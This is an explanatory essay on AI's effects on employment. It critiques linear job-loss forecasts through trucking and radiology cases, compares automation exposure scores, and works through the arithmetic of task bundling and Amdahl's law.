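# Why linear chains of job-loss reasoning mislead about AI's economic effects

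## What a linear chain of job-loss reasoning is

A linear chain of job-loss reasoning is a way of forecasting how a new technology will affect employment. The forecaster starts from the work a machine can do, infers how many people will lose their jobs, and then assumes losses in fixed proportion at the shops where those people spent their wages, at the shops' suppliers, and so on. The forecaster also assumes that prices, wages, spending habits and government policy stay the same. The fear behind such forecasts is older than artificial intelligence (AI). Albrecht (2026) recalls in *You are not a horse* that the economist Wassily Leontief was writing about it in the early 1980s.

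Rapid progress in AI has made the forecasts common again. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*). The office of Senator Bernie Sanders has warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, breaks the alarmed view into three premises: AI will become able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will adopt it quickly and lay off large numbers of people, and new jobs will not make up for the old ones. Only the first premise is about AI itself. The other two depend on how firms, customers and workers respond, and people who reason in a linear chain assume those responses without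 arguing for them.

### Proportional, knock-on and feedback chains

The chain has three common forms, and many forecasts combine them.

In the proportional form, a forecaster converts the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do into an equal share of jobs lost. A task is one type of work, such as reviewing a contract. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does, such as a paralegal's work of reviewing contracts, filing documents and talking to clients. If AI can do 40% of paralegals' tasks, the forecaster concludes that 40% of paralegals will lose their jobs. The starting number is often an exposure score, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

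The knock-on form adds the people whose income depended on those workers. For example, when there are fewer paralegals to buy lunch near the courthouse, the sandwich shop lets someone go. The forecaster usually expresses this as the number of further jobs lost for each original job lost.

In the feedback form of the chain, workers who lose their jobs spend less, so firms sell less and lay off more people, who then spend less too. Citrini Research, an investment-research firm, built a 2026 scenario on this form.

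### A forecast about truck drivers

One forecast of knock-on job losses, in American trucking, is now old enough to check. In *Self-Driving Trucks Are Going to Hit Us Like a Human-Driven Truck*, which BIEN, a basic-income network, dates to 14 May 2015, Santens argued for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. He started with the 3.5 million professional drivers counted by the industry's trade association, then added 5.2 million people who work in trucking but do not drive, for a total of 8.7 million. Next he added the restaurants and motels that serve drivers, and the small towns where their workers spend their pay. He ended with "well over 10 million" workers, along with their families, whose incomes depend at least partly on truckers.

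Some of the 5.2 million dispatch, load or repair trucks, work that driverless trucks would still need. Many more people earn part of their income from truckers than would lose their jobs without them. A diner that gets a fifth of its revenue from truckers would lose business but might well stay open. Yet later in the essay, Santens wrote of more than 3 million unemployed truckers and "millions more unemployed service industry workers".

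Santens expected the disruption to begin between 2020 and 2030, perhaps as early as 2025, and he thought the only real barrier was legal. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey, the number of heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers rose about 23% over the following decade, from 1,678,280 in May 2015 (*10-4! Employment and wages of truck drivers in 2015*, 2016) to 2,062,040 in May 2025 (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). Adding light-truck drivers and drivers who also sell goods brings the 2025 total to 3,454,520, very close to the 3.5 million with which Santens started, and the survey leaves out the self-employed.

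Employment in the trucking industry is a different count, which includes mechanics and clerks but omits the many drivers who work for wholesalers, factories and builders. It fell by almost 23,000 in the year to May 2026, to 1,424,800. In FreightWaves' *Up, then down* (2026), an analyst pointed to high fuel prices, changing regulation and years of minimal growth in freight rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation* gives a higher preliminary figure of 1,471,300 for October 2026, though data revisions may explain part of the difference.

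By 2025, self-driving trucks had not replaced drivers on anything like the scale that Santens feared, though his forecast window runs to 2030. The later links of his chain remain untested because the motels and small towns never lost their customers. The forecast failed at its first link, the replacement of drivers. Santens took a truck that Daimler had just licensed in Nevada as a sign that the technology was ready, even though it had a driver aboard to take over when needed. Tawil notes that reliable systems for self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Every later number in the forecast depended on the number of drivers replaced, so an error in that number affected all of them.

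Even a reliable self-driving truck would do only part of a truck driver's job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* says drivers' usual duties include securing cargo, inspecting trailers before and after each trip, logging their hours and cleaning the truck. Some drivers also load and unload. In an interview for Penn Today's *Science fiction or the future of trucking?*, Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who studies trucking, estimated that automation would likely eliminate a couple hundred thousand jobs, while other estimates ranged from 1.5 to 3 million. He also expected new local jobs, since a person would have to meet the truck, collect the trailer and make the final delivery.

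Santens's argument is stronger for single towns. He cites Glenrio, Texas, which declined into a ghost town after an interstate highway replaced Route 66. A town that depends on passing drivers can lose most of its income at once, and the knock-on chain fairly describes what happens to the people there. The chain misleads when a forecaster adds up the losses of many such towns and calls the total a national loss, because that total leaves out every place that gained.

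### What the chain holds fixed

Economists can analyze a change like this in partial or general equilibrium. Partial equilibrium analysis examines one market and holds the rest of the economy fixed. It could estimate, for example, how many drivers a haulage firm hires once driverless trucks are cheaper, if nobody's income and no other price changes. General equilibrium analysis lets prices, wages, spending and employment in all markets adjust to one another. It would also include the lower shop prices that result from cheaper freight, the other things shoppers buy with their savings, and the former drivers' moves into other occupations, where their arrival might push wages down.

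A knock-on chain moves from market to market, as general equilibrium analysis does, but it follows only the losses. When a haulage firm stops paying a driver $40,000 a year, the driver's town loses that spending, and the same $40,000, less the cost of the machine, goes to customers if freight rates fall or to the firm's owners if they do not. Albrecht organizes his argument around the question of where the saved money goes. Santens answers that it stays with the owners of capital and makes the country more unequal. That may be right, and it would matter a great deal to the people who lost the wages. But concluding that the economy shrinks requires a further argument that those owners spend too little of the money.

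The elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If freight becomes 1% cheaper and shippers send 2% more of it, the elasticity is 2. Where elasticity is near zero, a linear chain can be roughly right about a single workplace. Tawil gives the example of a store that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. Shoppers do not buy more groceries just because a kiosk scans them, so the store has three fewer jobs.

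The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. In a country that earns $100 and pays $60 of it in wages, the labor share is 60%. Albrecht warns against treating a falling labor share as falling demand for workers, as forecasters often do. If the same country later earns $140 and pays $70 in wages, the labor share has dropped to 50%, but total pay has risen by a sixth.

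### The lump-of-labor fallacy and its limit

The standard reply to forecasts of mass job loss is that they commit the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistake of assuming that there is "a certain fixed amount of work to be done", so that any work a machine does is lost to people. According to Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater*, the British writer David Schloss invented the mock "theory of the Lump of Labour" in an 1891 article on why working men disliked piece work. The quoted definition is his, as cited in Sandwichman's *If There Is Any Such Thing* (2017).

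Schloss's example was a worker who had begun to use a machine to make washers, the small metal rings that sit under a bolt. The economist Daniel Susskind retells it in a passage on Angry Bear. As the worker became more productive, the price of washers would fall, people would buy more of them, and there would be more work for his fellow workers too. A forecaster who uses the proportional form, reasoning from "the machine makes half the washers" to "half the washer-makers must go", misses this effect by assuming that the number of washers stays the same.

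The argument is now common in the debate over AI. In *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accuses AI pessimists of the old fallacy "with updated branding". His main historical example is farming, which employed about a third of American workers early in the twentieth century and about 2% by 2017, while the people who left farming found work in factories, offices and hospitals. Lichtenberg points out that the firm has invested billions of dollars in AI companies and has an interest in calming fears about them, but that does not make the history wrong. George concedes in a footnote that demand for some things has a limit, since few households want a third car, but he thinks it absurd to suppose that demand for thinking is anywhere near its limit.

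Susskind accepts that the amount of work is not fixed, but he thinks the standard reply based on this point is itself a mistake, which he calls the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". Technological progress does create more work, he told HRM Online, but people will not necessarily be the best placed to do it. His example is satellite navigation, which makes human drivers better today but will make the software better once software drives the car. Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, the summary of a lecture at Gresham College in London, explains that machines substitute for people at some tasks and raise the demand for people at the tasks that remain. Past generations worried needlessly, in his account, because they saw the substitution and underrated the rise in demand. He thinks that AI could now weaken that demand by taking over more and more of the remaining tasks.

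Susskind's point is a good one, and it limits what identifying the fallacy can prove. If a forecaster has assumed a fixed amount of work, the forecast does not follow from its premises, but mass job loss might still happen for other reasons. George's farm workers found new jobs because there were many things that tractors could not do. Whether something similar will hold for AI depends on which tasks it leaves to people and what those tasks pay, so anyone who predicts or rules out lasting unemployment needs an argument about both.

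### A running example

An invented case makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that an occupation has 1,000,000 workers and that AI can do 50% of its tasks, measured by working time. The proportional form predicts 500,000 lost jobs. Suppose further that each of these losses costs half a job elsewhere, in the businesses where the workers used to spend their pay. The knock-on form adds 250,000, for a total of 750,000. In symbols, with N workers, a share s of tasks that AI can do, and k further jobs for each job lost:

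total loss = N × s × (1 + k) = 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 750,000

A forecaster who uses the feedback form assumes that every lost job, wherever it occurs, leads to the loss of another half a job. The losses then run 500,000 + 250,000 + 125,000 and so on, and the sum approaches 1,000,000.

None of these figures comes from observing a labor market. They follow from the starting numbers together with five assumptions that the formula does not display:

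- Full use: every employer uses AI for every task it can do, and reorganizes the remaining work so that half the staff can do it.
- No price change: the service costs customers what it did before, so they buy the same amount of it.
- No new spending: the money that employers save on 500,000 salaries buys nothing else that people make or do.
- No new work: no new tasks appear for people, in this occupation or any other, and those who lose their jobs do not find different ones.
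- No policy response: the central bank leaves interest rates alone, and the government neither supports the incomes of the unemployed nor pays for retraining.

The result depends heavily on these choices. If employers used AI for only half of the work it could do, the formula would give 375,000 lost jobs instead of 750,000. The estimate can also be too low, because the 50% describes what AI can do at one moment. If AI became able to do 90% of the tasks, the same formula would give 1,350,000 lost jobs, more than the occupation ever had.

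## What AI exposure scores measure

Every figure in the running example depends on one input, the 50% of tasks that AI can do. For a real occupation, forecasters usually take that input from an exposure score. People then read the score as a measure of what AI can do, what it would be worth paying AI to do, what people already use AI for, or how many jobs will disappear. Most scores measure only the first, and even for that the published numbers differ widely. Two well-known estimates of the share of American jobs at high risk of automation are 47% and 9%, and both are based on the same 70 judgments by one group of researchers.

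### How researchers build a score

Most scores start from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks about 900 occupations into nearly 19,000 tasks. The entry for computer systems engineers, for example, includes the task "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems."

A rater then judges whether AI could do each task or make it much faster. Raters have included machine-learning researchers, paid annotators and, increasingly, language models, but rarely people who do the job. *AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity's survey of 28 widely cited publications, counted 13 that found AI was causing or would cause significant job displacement. More than half of those relied on an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do.

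Finally, the researcher converts the ratings into numbers, gives more weight to tasks that matter more or take longer, and adds them up for each occupation. This step can change the result more than the ratings do. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks that take equal time. A rater decides that a chatbot alone could halve the time for two of them, that it could do the same for another four with special software built around it, and that it could not help with the remaining four. The same ratings give a score of 20% if the researcher counts only the tasks that a chatbot can speed up by itself, 40% if tasks that need new software count half, and 60% if they count in full.

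### Why one estimate was 47% and another 9%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations with a more than 70% probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers at Oxford to label 70 occupations they felt sure about, giving each a 1 if computers could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. They gave 37 of them a 1, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). An algorithm then learned how these labels related to nine traits in the Labor Department's database, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used that pattern to calculate a probability for each of 702 occupations.

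Frey and Osborne checked the algorithm by hiding half the labels and seeing whether it could reproduce them. It scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The researchers had therefore labeled occupations consistently, but the check could not show that the labels were right. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that nobody can know whether an occupation is automatable until someone automates it.

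Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) applied Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to individual workers instead of whole occupations. Frey and Osborne had given every bookkeeping clerk in the United States a 98% probability. But in a survey of American workers, only 24% of those clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. Retail salespeople had a 92% probability, and only 4% worked without either.

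Arntz and colleagues then used a larger survey in which workers in 21 mostly rich countries reported what they did at work. They estimated how workers' tasks and personal characteristics related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities in the United States, and calculated a new probability for each worker. Most workers' probabilities moved toward the middle of the scale, and only 9% of American workers stayed above the 70% line. Counting only workers above that line exaggerates the gap between the two studies, because a worker whose probability falls from 98% to 65% is no longer counted, even though the job is still more likely than not to be automatable.

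Osborne and Frey (2018) objected in their reply, *Automation and the future of work*, that the lower estimate depends partly on workers' sex, education and income. A taxi driver with a doctorate therefore comes out safer from self-driving cars than one without, which makes no sense. The objection is fair, and a later OECD study that left out such details produced a somewhat higher estimate of 14%. Osborne and Frey also doubt that people in the same occupation do very different work, and they expect firms to simplify tasks until machines can do them. They may be right about taxi drivers, but the survey of bookkeepers is evidence against their view.

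### Scores for language models

In 2013, Frey and Osborne thought that creative and social work would be automated last. A decade later, chatbots such as ChatGPT could write and program. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score for tasks' exposure to the language models behind these chatbots. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The score counts a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 model both rated the tasks. The score does not distinguish between tasks where AI would help a worker and tasks where it would replace one.

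Their best-known result is that about 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% have at least half exposed. Both figures give half weight to tasks that would need extra software. According to the human raters, the share of workers with at least half of their tasks exposed ranges from 3%, if only tasks exposed to the language model by itself count, to 49%, if tasks that need extra software count in full.

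Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores put low-paid workers at the most risk, whereas Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 scores showed higher exposure in better-paid jobs. In occupations that need considerable preparation, the second-highest level, 34.5% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed, compared with none in the occupations that need the least preparation. If the 2023 scores are right, anyone who planned retraining around the 2013 scores would have targeted the wrong workers.

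In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tested how much the weight given to tasks that need extra software matters. Using GPT-4's ratings from 2023, they counted the American workers in occupations with a score above 50%. The count was 5.5 million when those tasks got no credit and 74.1 million when they got full credit. They point out that no data can settle the right weight, because it is a judgment about how much a speed-up that nobody has yet built should count today.

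They also had seven newer AI models re-rate the tasks. When the models worked from the task descriptions alone, 69.0 million workers were above the 50% line. When they also had news reports, research abstracts, details of the workplace and instructions to find the slowest part of each task, the number fell to 39.0 million. After a further adjustment to match how people use Anthropic's Claude models, the score for paralegals was 86%, up from 53% in 2023, and the score for court reporters was 21%, down from 96%.

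| Estimate | What the researchers scored | Who counts | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations | Workers in occupations with more than a 70% probability of being fully automatable | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues | Individual workers' jobs | Workers whose own job has a probability of at least 70% | 9% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, language model alone | Tasks | Workers with half or more of their tasks exposed | 3% |
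| Eloundou and colleagues, extra software at half weight | Tasks | Workers with half or more of their tasks exposed | 19% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, extra software at full weight | Tasks | Workers with half or more of their tasks exposed | up to 49% |
| Mouchel and colleagues, adjusted to Claude use | Tasks | Workers in occupations with a score above 50% | 23% |

### Scores based on observed use

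Since 2025, researchers have increasingly studied what people do with AI rather than what it could do. Anthropic, for example, sorts anonymized conversations and other Claude traffic by task. Mouchel and colleagues report that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match show any measurable use in such data.

That number is much lower than the capability scores, but it is not a clean measure of adoption. A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in Anthropic's data and Eloundou and colleagues rated it as at least partly exposed. If their raters judged a task out of reach in 2023, it gets a zero no matter how often people now use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) raises the same problem and rejects a score of this kind as independent evidence of adoption. The data also miss people who use other products, such as lawyers with specialized legal software. One platform's traffic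 can't show how many firms use AI, or for how much of their work.

### How far the measures agree

Current measures agree fairly well on how occupations rank by exposure. The 2023 scores and Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index have a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between a 2021 index and a new score for AI agents, which carry out whole sequences of tasks. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three AI models from different companies rated the same 17,951 tasks and ranked occupations similarly, though they gave some occupations quite different scores.

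This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters read the same task descriptions and may have overlooked the same things. It also depends on the weight given to each task. When Mouchel and colleagues counted only tasks that AI can speed up without extra software, the rank correlation between their index and the 2023 scores fell to 0.54. Among the tasks they marked as exposed, the 2023 ratings were barely better than chance at identifying those people use Claude for.

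Older scores fit even less well. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) finds that Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities have a weak negative correlation (−0.13) with a measure based on patents for newer technologies, but a correlation of 0.50 with one based on patents for older technologies. Frey and Osborne seem to have captured the automation of their own time better than later automation.

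A rough ranking is enough for an agency deciding which workers to help first, but a forecaster who multiplies the number of workers by a score needs the score's level to be right. The measures disagree most about these levels.

### What is worth automating

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out cost. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks that such a system might do, asked people familiar with the work how accurate it would have to be, and estimated the cost of building a system that accurate. They then compared that cost with the wages a firm would save.

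"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. They spend roughly 6% of their time checking food quality, so a camera system that did the checking could save about $14,000 a year. In the paper's base case, a system costs about $1.8 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain. The task is exposed to AI, but automating it would cost the bakery far more than it saved.

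Across American businesses outside farming, 36% of jobs included at least one exposed vision task, but only 8% included one that firms would save money by automating. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of all compensation, and those worth automating accounted for less than a quarter of that, or 0.4% of the total. Even if data and computing were free and a system needed only a small engineering team, the tasks worth automating would account for just under half of the pay for vision tasks.

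In a follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) considered firms that could automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. They found that work accounting for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating when each firm built its own system. Most of the savings came from partial automation, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first ones. The share worth automating rose sharply when one system served every firm with the same task.

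The 23% and 11% figures don't carry over to office work, because both assume that a firm pays to develop its own system, whereas a chatbot's maker can spread the cost over millions of users. But Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, also count the risks of errors, broken rules and a damaged reputation as costs of using AI, so a system can be more expensive than a person overall even when it is cheaper to run.

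### From exposure to use in the running example

A firm that finds AI worth paying for may still use it for only some of its work. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a task, such as reviewing contracts, and an instance of it, such as reviewing one contract. In their model, AI takes on a task one instance at a time, so it reviews some contracts but not others. Diffusion, the share of the work AI could do that is actually done with it, is therefore separate from exposure.

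In the running example, AI can do tasks that take up 50% of working time. Suppose that people use it on 40% of the instances of those tasks, or four contract reviews in ten. Then AI does 20% of the work:

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

Replacing 50% with 20% lowers the predicted job losses from 500,000 to 200,000 in the proportional form and from 750,000 to 300,000 in the knock-on form, even though AI's abilities are the same.

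The 20% still depends on AI doing the whole of each instance. If the 50% were the share of tasks exposed in Eloundou and colleagues' sense, AI might only halve the time each instance takes, which would save 10% of working time.

Diffusion can also rise quickly, even without any improvement in AI. In the most extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, which they do not present as a prediction, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm, separate the speed at which AI becomes able to do a task from the speeds at which firms hand out the tools, reorganize work around them and replace people. They consider replacement the slowest step and think it has barely begun. They still forecast the eventual loss of about 20 million American jobs, so separating these speeds does not require optimism about jobs.

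### How well old scores predicted job loss

Frey and Osborne's scores are old enough to be partly checked. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace most workers in transportation, office support and production, and wrote that this might take "perhaps a decade or two". *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Handel, 2022), a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, found little evidence of dramatic trends in occupations considered very vulnerable. Between 2008 and 2018, employment rose in many of the 11 occupations it examined, according to the summary in *AI Hasn’t Been So Bad for Jobs*.

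The Bureau of Labor Statistics does expect some of Frey and Osborne's high-risk groups to shrink, but slowly. It projects that employment will fall 3.9% in office and administrative support and 1.1% in production between 2024 and 2034. These are forecasts too, and Frey and Osborne warned that the bureau's projections assume normal technological progress and leave out breakthroughs.

Svanberg and colleagues ran a more formal test. Following an earlier study, they measured how likely people in each broad occupational group were to receive unemployment benefits between 2010 and 2020, and checked how much of the variation each score explained. Frey and Osborne's score explained 0.1%, Arntz and colleagues' score explained 10.7%, and Svanberg and colleagues' own computer-vision measures explained 10.9%. The test covers only broad occupational groups in the years before ChatGPT, and people lose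 jobs for many reasons besides automation.

Osborne and Frey have defended their study by saying it "wasn't even a prediction" and gave no indication of pace. In 2013, however, they described their probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the most automatable occupations going relatively soon. They also wrote in their original paper that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, so anyone who multiplies the 47% by the size of the workforce to count lost jobs is making an estimate they declined to make.

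## Why automating tasks does not remove the same share of jobs

In the running example, AI does 20% of the work of an occupation with 1,000,000 workers, and the proportional form turns that into 200,000 lost jobs. But if AI takes over a fifth of each worker's tasks, every worker still has the rest to do. To cut jobs, an employer has to divide the remaining work of five people among four. How easily the employer can do that and what the four then earn depend on how the tasks fit together.

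### Tasks that must stay together

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) observe that employers pay for bundles of tasks, not for tasks one at a time. In their model, a job has two tasks and AI can do one of them. If the bundle is weak, AI can do its task alone while a person does the other. The job narrows, and if customers buy little more when the price falls, the employer needs fewer people. If the bundle is strong, the employer cannot split the tasks, so the worker keeps the whole job and AI helps them do one of the tasks better.

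Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance lists three things that can hold a bundle of tasks together: the need to synchronize actions, knowledge that carries over from one task to another, and results that an employer can measure only jointly. Filing a travel expense claim is a small example of the second. Autor and Thompson (2025) point out in *Expertise* that it takes no special skill but is hard to hand over completely, because only the traveler knows why each expense arose.

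A weak bundle of tasks can look strong to a forecaster for years. Tasks may be part of the same job because they belong together, or because nobody has had a reason to separate them.

### The part that stays human limits the speed-up

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. Verschuere and Cameron apply it to jobs. If AI takes on a share p of the working time and makes that part s times faster, then

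speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

In the running example, p is 0.2. Even if AI did its part instantly and perfectly, output per worker could rise by at most 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25). If AI halved the time its part takes, the gain would be about 11%. Time people spend checking AI's work would reduce these gains.

The law is consistent with the proportional forecast only in an extreme case, in which AI's part of the work takes no human time and sales do not grow. The speed-up is then 1.25, so 800,000 people can produce what 1,000,000 did, and 200,000 jobs would go. If AI only halved the time that its part takes and sales stayed flat, 100,000 jobs would go.

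| Share of the work AI takes over | Highest possible output per worker | Workers needed for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 800,000 |
| 50% | 2 times | 500,000 |
| 80% | 5 times | 200,000 |
| 90% | 10 times | 100,000 |

Amdahl's law becomes much less reassuring as AI's share of the work grows. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". By the table's arithmetic, there is enough of that work for everyone only if customers want ten times as much of the service.

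In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives a reason to think some of the gap would close. When a good result depends on every step, a worker relieved of routine tasks can put more care into the remaining steps, which improves the whole service. For example, a lawyer freed from document review can spend that time on strategy. But Gans accepts that the firm might need fewer lawyers.

Verschuere and Cameron estimate that AI can automate at most 12% of the work in construction, 68% in information, technology and finance, and 75% in customer service. They argue that better models will not raise these limits, because the remaining work is physical, regulated or dependent on relationships. That claim is too strong, since governments can change regulations and customers can get used to dealing with machines.

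### When the remaining work gets harder or easier

In Autor and Thompson's model, automation's effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks it removes. A worker must be able to do every task left in the job, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies. Automating the easy tasks leaves a job that fewer people qualify for, so pay rises and employment falls. If the hard tasks are automated instead, more people can do the job, so pay falls and employment rises.

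Their main example is two clerical occupations that both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the pricing and record-keeping that had required training, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. A score based only on routine tasks would have been similar for both occupations.

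Autor and Thompson then tested the idea on 303 American occupations over the same period, measuring expertise by how rare and specialized the words in each task description were. They report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that wages rose by 18% when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical difference between occupations. They also found that occupations that lost tasks shrank.

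The evidence on pay is stronger than the explanation for employment. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen because each clerk could do more and businesses needed a limited amount of bookkeeping, but their model rules this out by assumption.

In this theory, the same AI tool can also raise pay for some workers in an occupation and lower it for others. Routine coding is a small part of a senior programmer's job but a junior programmer's main skill. Autor and Thompson therefore expect AI that writes code to raise senior pay and lower entry-level pay, while possibly letting more people into the field. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, likewise find that changes in the mix of tasks have large and uneven effects on earnings. Even an accurate forecast of the number of jobs would not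 show these effects on pay.

### Radiologists, ten years after the forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

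Much of the technology arrived. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* counted more than 700 radiology models with clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), some of which beat radiologists on benchmark tests. The American College of Radiology's own list has more than 500 products, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*

Demand for radiologists rose anyway. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that the number working in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology posts, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

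One reason is that most jobs combine several tasks, and automating one leaves the others to be done. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. By Amdahl's law, even fully automating image reading would raise their output to at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6 times as much. One commenter objected that the total includes meals, teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists never do. If reading takes 60% of a typical radiologist's day, the limit is 2.5 times.

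The bundle of tasks can't be the whole explanation, because AI has not taken over reading images either. Most models look for one finding in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points outside the hospital that supplied their training data. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can also slow radiologists down, because they must track down every finding and decide whether it is real.

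In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that showing professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, hospitals should usually give each case either to a person or to AI, and rarely to both. This weakens the argument that bundling tasks together protects jobs, because a hospital that divided cases this way would need fewer people to read scans.

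American hospitals have strong reasons not to sort cases this way. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. The FDA sets a much higher standard for software that works without a physician, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover its diagnoses. Meanwhile the population is aging and more people have health insurance, so doctors order more scans.

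Few occupations have all of these protections, so radiology is a poor guide to how many jobs will survive elsewhere. But it is good evidence that a forecaster can be largely right about what AI will do and wrong about employment. Where mistakes do less harm and no law requires a person, machines have taken over more of the work. Works in Progress notes that they make 94% of content-moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

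### When bundles come apart

Amdahl's law treats the human share of a job as fixed. AI agents can shrink it, because a person need not check every step. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model this with a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps as one chain, the data scientist checks only the finished report. If each check takes half an hour, the chain needs half an hour of checking, compared with an hour and a half for three separate uses of AI.

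Errors build up along the chain. If AI gets each of three steps right 90% of the time, it completes all three correctly only 73% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 97% of the time. A firm might therefore ignore small improvements in AI for years and then hand over the whole chain at once. It might include a step that a person would do better, because giving that step to a person would mean an extra check.

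Demirer and colleagues found signs of chaining in data on Claude use. AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the steps next to it. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did less when those steps were scattered. Two jobs with the same exposure score can therefore have very different prospects.

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* argues that if one person can catch the errors of fifty bookkeeping agents, a firm has little reason to keep its bookkeepers for the 20% of tasks that the agents leave over. The example is hypothetical. For fifty bookkeepers, that 20% adds up to ten full-time jobs, so one reviewer is enough only if the agents have also made most of the remaining work unnecessary. Even if all of that work still needed doing, the firm could pool it into ten jobs and cut the other forty.

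Freelance work shows what happens where clients already buy tasks separately. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, compares ChatGPT use with job postings on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, postings for content writing, a common use of ChatGPT, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Projects involving AI more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before, and their fixed-price budgets were about 52% larger than those of other projects in the same category and month. Substitution explains only part of the pattern, since 20 of the 63 categories of work did not fit it.

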